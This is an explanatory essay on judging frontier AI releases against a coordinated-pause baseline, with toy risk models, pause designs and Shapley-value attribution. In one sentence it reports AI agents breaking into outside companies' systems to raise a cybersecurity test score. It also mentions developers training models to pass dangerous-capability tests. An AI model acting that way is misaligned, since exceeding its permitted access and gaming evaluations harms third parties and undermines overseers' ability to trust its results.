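# Coordinated pause as the baseline for judging frontier AI deployment

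## What the comparison with a coordinated pause measures

A coordinated pause is a halt or limit on frontier AI work (work on the most capable general-purpose systems) that binds all the leading developers at once. No such pause is in force, but it can serve as a baseline for judging a company's release of a new model. The comparison measures how much likelier a catastrophe is after the release than it would be if every developer had held back together. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, up to human extinction. The increase in risk measured this way is usually far larger than the figure the company would give for the same release.

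Suppose a company releases a new frontier model, and its chief executive says the world is safer than if the company had stayed out of the business. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, defends Anthropic's existence in this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a careful developer can lower overall risk by publishing safety techniques that rivals adopt and by attracting staff whom rivals then try to win back by copying its practices. A critic answers that the release is dangerous and that the company is using its rivals as an excuse. The essay *marginal risk is bs*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. It argues that developers ought to be coordinating to build no AI that poses unacceptable risks, and that the recklessness of others is a poor excuse for one's own.

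These two people can agree on every fact. A toy model in a reader's comment under *marginal risk is bs* helps show why. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. Each has a 10% chance of having aligned it by then, meaning that it behaves as intended well enough not to kill everyone. The first superintelligence built determines the outcome. The probability that at least one developer builds one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and 90% of those cases end in disaster, so the total risk is 89.3%. With only two developers, the risk is 86.4%, so the third adds just 2.9 percentage points even though it is as reckless as the others.

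Now change one number, which the commenter did not do, and give the third developer a 30% chance of alignment. Since each of the three is equally likely to be first, the total risk falls to 82.7%. That is 3.7 points lower than in the two-developer world, so the chief executive is right. It is also 82.7 points higher than in a world where none of the three builds anything, so the critic is right too. (The chief executive's bar is a low one, incidentally. Any chance of alignment above about 19% would do, and the bar sits that low because the other two developers are so bad.)

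The figures are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal. The commenter concedes that it ignores the possibility of coordination, and *marginal risk is bs* notes in a footnote that more developers means more competition, which might encourage more risk-taking. If the third developer's arrival makes the other two hurry, the 3.7 points could easily disappear. Even so, the model shows that the same release can lower risk by one comparison and raise it enormously by another.

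### Absolute risk, added risk and the baseline

The absolute risk of a world is the total probability of catastrophe in it, 82.7% in the example. The baseline is the world with which one compares a deployment. Added risk is the difference between the two:

added risk = P(catastrophe, with the deployment) − P(catastrophe, in the baseline world)

Most of the literature calls added risk "marginal risk." *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and notes that the right baseline may depend on the context or objective.

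The chief executive and the critic judge the release against different baselines. In the race baseline, this developer abstains and the others carry on as they would. In the pause baseline, all frontier developers hold back together. The coordination gap is the risk in the race baseline minus the risk in the pause baseline, which is 86.4 points in the toy model. Neither baseline includes the release, so the gap does not depend on how careful the release is.

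Comparing the release with a coordinated pause therefore removes both this company's model and the race among other developers. The 82.7 points that the critic counts are the sum of −3.7, the company's own effect, and 86.4, the effect of no developer having paused. That sum does not establish whether it is fair to hold a company responsible for all of it, or whether the release is net-harmful, meaning worse than the baseline once both risks and benefits are counted.

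Williams and colleagues observe that added risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. When evaluators can examine the baseline, they can give the same test to two models, or to a model and a person, and compare the scores without knowing how dangerous either is in absolute terms. This advantage mostly disappears when the baseline is a pause, because evaluators cannot test a world in which the companies stopped.

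### The baselines in use

People use human performance, the most familiar baseline, to decide whether to hand a task over to a machine. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. They compare the system with that process because the correct answers needed to score either one are often missing or arrive too late. This comparison covers only the process being replaced, so a system can outperform the people who did the work and still belong to a technology that makes the world more dangerous.

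A comparison with the company's previous model is meant to show what an upgrade changes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a pre-release test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran in 2024 on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Companies use a competitor's model as the baseline when judging whether a safeguard still achieves anything, because criminals can switch to a rival's model if it is equally capable and has weaker protections. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. They fear the practice will erode standards. European transport regulation has a similar principle, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.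 But regulators have usually reviewed the railway systems that set that standard, while a rival AI company's newest model may have had no comparable review.

Comparing today's world with the world before modern AI shows how much AI has added in total. In practice, "before modern AI" tends to mean 2023, and Anthropic uses the best models of that year as a reference point in one of its weapons thresholds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern systems, for instance by assuming only 2023-level technology. The paper contrasts it with a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available, whoever made them.

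The gap between a pre-AI baseline and a post-AI baseline grows with time, because the first stays fixed while the second rises with every release. An example in *marginal risk is bs* has ten companies each raising the risk by 1% in a month. A company that measures against the world just before its own release can truthfully report 1% every time. Measured against 2023, the same releases add 10% after one month, and the total keeps rising. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that under a shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe as an increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Its review of developers' policies also found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use, which makes a reported "small increase" hard to interpret.

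Fixing the baseline in the past also has a drawback. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a static historical standard is consistent but could handicap a developer whose rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. An assessment that moves with the ecosystem avoids this problem but invites "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, previous models and competitors' models as baselines that developers use, and finds no baseline shared across organisations.

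A coordinated pause is missing from that list and from the similar one that Williams and colleagues give. Mainly critics bring it into the argument, often without naming it. It measures how much the actual world, with this release, differs from one in which the developers had managed to stop together. Like a pre-AI baseline, it removes the race, but a pause on new work leaves existing models in place. Any danger those models pose today is present in both worlds, so the comparison excludes it, whereas a 2023 baseline counts it in full.

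The race baseline is a forecast of what competitors would build if this company stood aside, including anything they would do differently as a result. It is close to, but not the same as, a comparison with competitors' existing models, which can already be tested.

### Pausing together, pausing alone, and pacing

Public debate about slowing AI down mixes up several proposals that would give very different baselines. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives one of the more exact descriptions of a joint halt. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers are notified and pause related work too. The developers resume only under certain conditions, after the capabilities have been analyzed and adequate precautions taken. The pause is coordinated because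 it extends to companies whose own models haven't failed a test.

A unilateral pause is a halt by one developer while the others continue. OpenAI paused in 2026 after its AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. A unilateral pause by the company being judged is the same as the race baseline, in which that company stops and its rivals continue. In the toy model, this baseline gives 86.4%, which is worse than the 82.7% with the careful developer taking part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) raises the same concern more generally, that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe.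 This concern doesn't count against a coordinated pause, because the rivals stop too.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the back of the car. In the toy model, all three developers would keep building, and the aim would be to raise their 10% chance of alignment. Coordinated pacing could also be a baseline. Its risk would be lower than the race's unless the extra time achieved nothing, but whether it would be higher or lower than a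 pause's depends on what happens when the pause ends.

The same people can favour one of these and reject another. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism to let leading developers and governments collectively slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because one can want the option of a pause without wanting to use it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally, and a lack of technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier.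 If the signatories are right, the race baseline is the more realistic forecast for now, though it is debatable whether realism is what matters most in a baseline.

### Why a safety specification needs a baseline

The choice of baseline becomes a technical requirement when someone tries to define "safe enough" in a form that a computer could check. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024, in a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

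Other industries guard against catastrophe with absolute limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear standard under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. These limits work because each applies to the failure of a particular aircraft or plant, whereas the total probability of an AI catastrophe depends on every developer. If the specification in the toy model limited that total to 1%, the verifier would reject everything the third company might release, even a product as harmless as a pocket calculator, because the other two developers have already brought the total to 86.4%.

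The natural repair is to limit what the system adds:

P(catastrophe, with the deployment) − P(catastrophe, in the baseline world) ≤ x

Until someone specifies the baseline world, the second term is undefined and the verifier has nothing to prove. If x is one percentage point, the careful developer's model passes against the race baseline, where it adds −3.7 points, but fails against the pause baseline, where it adds 82.7 points. The system, the world model and the limit are the same in both cases. Both proofs would be valid, so an auditor would find no mistake in either. People have to choose the baseline in the specification, before anything is proved.

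The choice of baseline also determines how much the world model has to cover. The race baseline requires a prediction of what rivals do when one company abstains, while the pause baseline requires a description of an agreement that does not exist, including who is bound by it, who cheats, how long it lasts, and what safety research gets done in the meantime. In the toy model, nobody ever builds anything under a pause, so the baseline risk was zero. If instead the pause lasted two years, nobody learned anything, and the same three developers then resumed the same race, the baseline risk would also be 82.7%, and the release would add no risk.

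## Describing the pause in enough detail to compare with it

As the toy model showed, "everyone pauses" can describe a world with no danger from new AI or one as dangerous as the race. So before estimating anything, we have to specify who takes part, what they stop doing, what triggers the pause, how long it lasts and how it ends. We also have to specify how the parties check on each other, how much work continues in secret or outside the agreement, and what people do with the time. Several published designs answer most of these questions, but in very different ways.

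### What a pause switches off

Training a new model, using it inside the company, releasing it and letting it do AI research are separate activities, and a pause can stop some of them while the others go on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for the monthly chance of catastrophe that separates the danger of having powerful models from the danger of building more powerful ones:

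hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use. Capability rises at speed v, and k(F) is the danger of each further step. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and both dangers shrink as S grows.

A halt in training sets v to zero but leaves h(F) unchanged, so the danger from existing models falls only if somebody does safety research. If companies merely stop releasing models, v stays the same and F keeps rising inside the companies. The formula is a simplification, but it is useful for sorting the pause designs.

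### A pause that starts with a failed test

The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
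3. The other developers learn of the failure, directly or through an auditor or regulator, and stop the same activities.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

A company can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights (the files that let anyone run it), so participants would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models. Alaga and Schuett leave open where the thresholds should lie and how to decide whether two models are similar.

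A coordinated pause could take four forms: voluntary pausing under public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a legal requirement. These differ mainly in who checks compliance and who decides when to resume. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, and those whose models passed evaluation will probably want to restart first.

This scheme is awkward as a baseline. If no model fails, nobody pauses, and the baseline world is the race with more testing. Anyone using it has to estimate how often the tests would catch a dangerous model, allowing for developers who train their models to pass them. The scheme's first step also requires the dangerous model to exist already.

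### A long halt on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want the pause to begin before anyone has trained a superintelligent model. They argue that once one exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is far more invasive.

They propose a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. They want broad membership because they think an American pause alone might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a US–China deal without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training), and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.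 Some existing models needed more than the upper limit; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

A limit on computation alone would not restrain AI capabilities for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of a threefold saving each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances general AI or would undermine verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover. A baseline has to specify this, because a loose definition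 would let much of the yearly saving continue.

To verify the limits on training, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. To verify the limits on research, governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This would be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project by other means.

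Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. Industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments would gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse, though Scher and colleagues expect the race to carry a greater risk of authoritarianism. They also say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

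### Slowing down instead of stopping

A pacing rule lowers v without bringing it to zero. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes several such rules for American companies, with a complete stop until one of them is ready.

One rule would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish its safety research, because an auditor would otherwise struggle to tell it from capability research. Publication would discourage mislabeling, since few companies will pay for advances that their competitors can read for free. A second rule would let a model do or assist with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A third would cap the existential risk that outside assessors attribute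 to each company, for instance at 1% a month.

Two such rules can delay superintelligence by the same amount and still give different baselines. The fixed shares of computing power cause most of their delay while models are relatively weak. The nine-month rule allows faster progress early and slows it later, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes a narrower version. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. They would encourage companies that crossed a threshold to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI or making the research safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so this baseline could differ little from the race.

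All these rules could apply to American companies alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a domestic rule can delay frontier development by about a year at most. If Chinese developers count among the leading ones, a halt by American companies alone would not be a coordinated pause.

### How long the parties keep to it

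An agreement can also become harder to keep over time. Chipmakers go on making chips during a pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a leader that has paused would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years in. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to respond to cheating and so needs more monitoring to deter it.

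Gan finds that cooperation can last for as long as this monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, which is 18.9 months in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so the decimal places are not meaningful. But anyone who uses a five-year pause as a baseline needs some reason to think the parties will still be complying in the fourth year.

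The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, includes a coordinated pause from 2035 to 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, defends the pause and reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The co-author separately puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20%, although a well-run Chinese project might divert only 0.5% of the world's computing power.

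Plan A would make the computing power built since the deal easy to destroy in case the deal breaks down. America's new data centres would go to Mongolia and China's to Canada, where their owners could blow them up but not defend them. A baseline with no plan for the accumulated chips has to include the faster race they would make possible if the deal broke down.

### What happens in the meantime, and at the end

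The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it achieves. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a five-year pause could reduce risk far more than a ten-year one if developers carefully built more capable AIs, used them for safety work, and agreed to use safer but less efficient methods. A ten-year pause at a low level of capability might produce research that doesn't apply to later systems, just as safety research from before the transformer (the design behind today's language models) might have been mostly useless afterwards.

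Scher and colleagues would not rely on this. They doubt that early human-level AIs will be trustworthy enough to help, or that trustworthy ones could solve the problem quickly, and they would stop sooner and for longer. The two camps therefore mean different things by "pause". In the first camp's version, AIs at a dangerous level of capability do much of the safety research, while in Scher and colleagues' version people do it more slowly with weaker models.

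Treaties offer little guidance on when to end a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for declaring the purpose achieved and ending the whole agreement. Their exit terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke grades several ways to end a pause. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether the danger has passed, and developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the final months preparing to surge ahead. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope is a better guide, though harder to verify. Finke recommends combining the two in a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming. If the members cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it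 end. A member could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events, so the pause would be secure for only four months at a time.

Somebody also has to make these decisions. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make computing power visible to governments but includes no decision procedures.

### Three pauses side by side

The table compares a pause on releases with the AI Futures Project's compute-share rule and the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. The release pause is a hypothetical minimum in which every leading company agrees not to release any new frontier models for six months.

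| Choice | Six-month pause on release | Compute-share pacing rule | Long halt on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every leading company | American frontier companies | The US and China, then as many countries as possible |
| What stops | Release of new frontier models | Most capability research, which falls to about 5% of computing power | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence |
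| What continues | Training, internal use, automated AI research | All of these, with capability research much reduced | Use of existing models, specialised AI, small training runs |
| Trigger | An agreed date | Roughly when AI can fully automate coding, or earlier | The start of the agreement, before anyone trains a dangerous model |
| Length | Six months | About a year, or longer if China joins | Possibly decades |
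| Verification | Easy, since anyone can see a release | Auditors inside the companies | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers |
| Leakage | Theft of unreleased models; companies outside the pact | Chinese developers | Secret state projects; countries outside the coalition |
| Use of the time | Up to each company | 25% of computing power on published safety research | Research on alignment and on problems such as unemployment |
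| End | Automatic | The government loosens the rule, for instance if China is about to overtake | Proven alignment research, expert consensus, controls on misuse, a monitored global project |
| Risks that remain | Loss of control inside a company; a jump in capability when the pause ends | Continued progress towards dangerous systems; a race with China | Misuse of existing models; secret projects; a breakdown followed by a faster race |

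The release pause is the easiest to verify, but it leaves most of the danger in place. Alaga and Schuett warn that limiting deployment is not enough, because developers could keep improving their methods and make a sudden leap once the pause ends.

### A checklist for the pause world

Someone who wants to use a pause as a baseline should be able to answer these questions, with numbers where possible:

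1. Which developers and countries take part, and how far behind is the strongest one outside?
2. Which activities stop out of training, internal use, release and automated AI research, and above what threshold?
3. What starts the pause, and how capable are the best models by then?
4. How long is the pause meant to last, and how likely is it to collapse sooner?
5. Who checks compliance, and what would they probably miss?
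6. How much computing power and knowledge reaches secret or outside projects, and how far do those projects get?
7. Who does safety research in the meantime, and on which models? How many chips pile up?
8. Who decides to resume, on what evidence, and how fast does development go afterwards?

The most common errors come from leaving some of these questions blank. Leaving questions 4 to 6 blank amounts to assuming perfect compliance with the pause. If the pause in the toy model instead has a 50% chance of collapsing into the same race, and otherwise lasts forever, the baseline risk is about 41% rather than zero, and the release adds about 41 percentage points rather than 82.7.

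A pause with no end is a legitimate baseline for someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence. More often, an analyst assumes one by accident, by counting catastrophes only up to the day the pause is due to end. This makes the pause look safer than it is because it leaves out the risk after development restarts. The count has to run to the same date with the pause and with the release, well past the restart. If the pause raised all three developers' chances of alignment to 50% and they then raced as before, the baseline risk would be 49.6%, and the release would add about 33 percentage points.

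An analyst can also err in the other direction by describing a pause in which the time goes unused. If safety research stops along with everything else, S in Gan's formula never grows, and the pause appears to achieve almost nothing. Chips would still accumulate during the pause. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months and the speed of research doubles every year, so after two years developers would restart four times as fast, with less time to learn anything as capabilities increase. A pause could go this badly, and *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* says that a badly run one could leave the world worse off than before. Anyone who expects that should state it under question 7 and defend it like any other forecast.

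## Calculating added risk against a pause

Once someone has described the pause and estimated the probability of catastrophe under it, they can calculate added risk by subtraction, but several different subtractions look like reasonable measures of the risk one developer adds. Four made-up percentages are enough to show how much the results can differ.

Two developers, one careful and one reckless, each choose whether to deploy a new frontier model or hold back. The table gives an illustrative chance of catastrophe by a fixed date well after any pause would have ended.

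| | Reckless developer pauses | Reckless developer deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer pauses | 5% | 21% |
| Careful developer deploys | 7% | 20% |

The 5% is the risk that remains under a coordinated pause. If only the careful developer deploys, the risk is slightly higher, at 7%. If the reckless developer is deploying anyway, the careful one's presence lowers the risk from 21% to 20%. One story that fits these numbers is that the careful developer's model always adds 2 points of danger, while the safety techniques it publishes make its rival's model 3 points less dangerous. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the story, but the story helps in judging the results. (Real estimates of the four figures would be far less certain than these.)

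### Three answers for the careful developer

Suppose both developers deploy, so the risk is 20%. There are three ways to calculate what the careful developer adds:

- If the rival deploys anyway: 20 − 21 = −1 point
- If the rival pauses: 7 − 5 = +2 points
- If the comparison is with both pausing: 20 − 5 = +15 points

The −1 and the +2 each come from changing only the careful developer's decision, while the +15 comes from changing both its decision and its rival's.

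A company that expects its competitors to carry on regardless will cite the figure of −1. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That argument depends on the other risks being unavoidable. If the reckless developer would pause, the right figure for a lone deployment is +2, and the careful developer would be making things worse by deploying.

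The careful developer minimizes risk by matching its rival's choice to deploy or pause. The reckless developer minimizes risk by pausing in either case, since its deployment adds 16 points when the careful developer pauses and 13 when the careful developer deploys. Two developers who cared only about this risk and believed these numbers would both pause. They would race only if at least one of them wanted something else or believed different numbers.

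Anthropic's policy has a somewhat similar condition. If the company has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### The developer's own contribution and the coordination gap

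As in the three-developer toy model, the +15 and the −1 differ by exactly the coordination gap. To see why, take the risk when both deploy, subtract the risk when only the rival deploys, and then add it back:

R(both deploy) − R(both pause)
= [R(both deploy) − R(only the rival deploys)] + [R(only the rival deploys) − R(both pause)]

The left-hand side is the added risk against a pause. On the right, the first bracket is the developer's own contribution, which is its added risk against the race, and the second is the coordination gap. For the careful developer:

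15 = −1 + 16

The equation holds whatever the four percentages are. With more than two developers, "the rival" becomes "all the others" and nothing else changes.

Epidemiologists use the same method. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) examine how much of the burden of stroke comes from smoking, high blood pressure, diet and other risk factors. They remove the factors from a modelled population one at a time and record how much disease disappears at each step. The order changes the size of each step but not the total. Likewise, removing the careful developer and then the reckless one takes the risk from 20% up to 21% and then down to 5%, for reductions of −1 and 16 percentage points, a total of 15. Removing the reckless developer first takes the risk down to 7% and then to 5%, for reductions of 13 and 2 points, which also total 15.

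Ferguson and colleagues also warn of a bias that could easily affect the AI calculation. Improving people's diets changes their blood pressure, so an analyst who removes bad diets but holds blood pressure fixed will get the later steps wrong. Similarly, the 21% has to reflect how the reckless developer would behave without its careful rival, perhaps without safeguards it had adopted only to keep up appearances.

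The decomposition shows that even a developer that lowers risk will look harmful whenever the coordination gap is larger than the reduction. In the example, the careful developer would have to take more than 16 points off a total of 21 for its score against a pause to be negative. A product with no effect on risk would score +16, which is worse than the careful developer's +15.

Staying out of the race also scores +16, as long as the reckless developer deploys. The careful developer therefore scores +15 if it deploys and +16 if it abstains, and the difference is the same −1 as before. Subtracting the same 5% from both options can't change which is lower, so if the rival's behaviour is fixed, the pause comparison and the race comparison always rank one developer's options in the same order. They differ in whether the better option counts as an increase in risk, because the careful developer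 cannot reach a score of zero against the pause unless its rival also pauses.

### The same score for both developers

The reckless developer's score against a pause is also 20 − 5 = +15. The two developers' scores always match because the calculation compares only the world where both deploy with the world where both pause, whichever developer is under review.

The two scores do have very different components:

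- Careful developer: 15 = −1 + 16
- Reckless developer: 15 = 13 + 2

The coordination gap differs between developers because their race baselines differ. The risk is 21% if the careful developer abstains and the reckless one carries on, but 7% if the reckless developer abstains and the careful one carries on. Publishing the figure of 15 without its components omits the information that distinguishes the two companies.

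With a shared score, each developer also gets credit for the other's improvements. Suppose the reckless developer adopted better safeguards and the risk with both deploying fell from 20% to 12%. Both scores would drop from +15 to +7, even though the careful developer had changed nothing.

### Charges that add up to too much

The other defect is that the two charges sum to 30 points, although the difference between the actual world and the pause is only 15. With ten developers, the charges would sum to ten times the difference. This is a problem if people treat the charges as shares of the difference, but not if they treat each one as a statement about the joint outcome. For example, a regulator that fined each company in proportion to the risk it had added would collect for the same 15 points twice.

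*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) describes a charity puzzle with the same figures. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. The project needs both donations, so each donor can claim all 15 units, and together they claim 30. If Alice alone had kept her money, all 15 units would have been lost. The pause comparison counts the 15 points twice for a different reason, which is that each developer's charge assumes that the other one stops too. If the careful developer alone had stayed out, the risk would have gone up.

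The race comparison doesn't add up either. The developers' contributions are −1 and 13, which sum to 12 and leave 3 points unassigned. In some cases it can leave the whole total unassigned. Sempere supposes that ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early language model, and make it freely available, and that the first copy is enough to do 10 million units of damage. Under the race comparison, each person adds zero because the damage would have happened without them. Compared with a world in which all ten held back, each adds the full 10 million, for a total of 100 million. A critic of the race baseline is probably worried about cases like this one, and with good reason, because it attributes no damage to any of the ten people who together did a great deal of it.

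Medical statisticians have long worked with such sums. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that the fractions of a disease attributable to different risk factors can add up to more than 100%, because smoking, inactivity and a poor diet may together cause one heart attack. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which nobody is exposed to more than one hazard. One hazard doubles the risk of cancer for 20% of the population and another triples it for a different 30%. The hazards account for 17% and 37.5% of cases when calculated separately, or about 54% in total, but only 44% when calculated together. The figures are all correct, but the separate percentages are not shares of the same total, so they cannot be added.

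### Dividing the 15 points

If someone does want to divide the total risk into shares, they would usually use the Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines it by having the players join a group one at a time in random order, with every order equally likely. Each player's value is the average amount the player adds to the group already there.

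For the two developers, start from the coordinated pause and let them resume one at a time:

| Order of joining | Careful developer adds | Reckless developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, then reckless | 7 − 5 = 2 | 20 − 7 = 13 |
| Reckless, then careful | 20 − 21 = −1 | 21 − 5 = 16 |
| Average | 0.5 | 14.5 |

The shares sum to 15 points because, in each order, the steps lead from the pause to the world where both developers deploy. Unlike the pause comparison, this division assigns nearly all of the added risk to the reckless developer. In the GPT-2 case, it assigns each of the ten people a tenth of the damage.

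Shapley proved that this method is the only way of dividing a total that meets a few simple conditions: the shares add up to the total, players with the same effect get the same share, and the shares for two games combined are the sums of the shares for each. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, proposed using the method to divide the risk of a financial crisis among banks. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to the actions of interacting AI agents, with risk measured as a deviation from a safe baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used it to find which steps in a cyberattack account for the extra risk from AI. In that analysis, a share can be negative when a risk factor went down.

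Tarashev and colleagues also explain the method's fairness by noting that any risk that arises from two banks being in the system together is split equally between them. If each deployed alone, the two AI developers would add 2 and 16 points, or 18 in total. Together they add 15, which is 3 points less. Each developer gets half of that reduction, so their shares are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 16 − 1.5 = 14.5.

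An equal split is less obviously fair in this case. In the earlier story, the 3-point reduction comes entirely from safety techniques that the careful developer published, yet the reckless developer gets half the credit for using them. If the careful developer got all the credit, the shares would be −1 and 16. The Shapley division can't assign credit this way because it uses only the four percentages, and we can't tell from them who was responsible for the improvement.

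### What the division assumes

Weighting every order equally is an assumption, and in the example even the sign of the careful developer's share depends on it. If p is the weight on the order in which the reckless developer goes first, the careful developer's share is 2 − 3p, which is 0.5 when p is one half and negative when p exceeds two thirds. Someone who thinks the reckless developer started the race, and that this matters, might set p to 1. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) lists generalisations of the Shapley value that allow unequal weights or exclude some orders. Sempere prefers to ignore the order, since otherwise people could improve their scores by choosing when to join. For example, a developer could wait for a rival to go first and then report a reduction in risk.

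The division also depends on who counts as one party. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that get more people to use a government's vaccination programme. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as a single party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all needed. Either AI developer could exploit this to lower its own share without changing how dangerous any model is. If the careful developer reorganised as two firms, one that trains the model and one that runs it, nothing would reach customers unless both took part. The reckless developer would come last in a third of the six possible orders, adding 13 points, and would add 16 in the rest, so its share would rise to 15. The two careful firms' combined share would be zero. If the reckless developer split itself up instead, the careful developer's share would rise from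 0.5 to 1.

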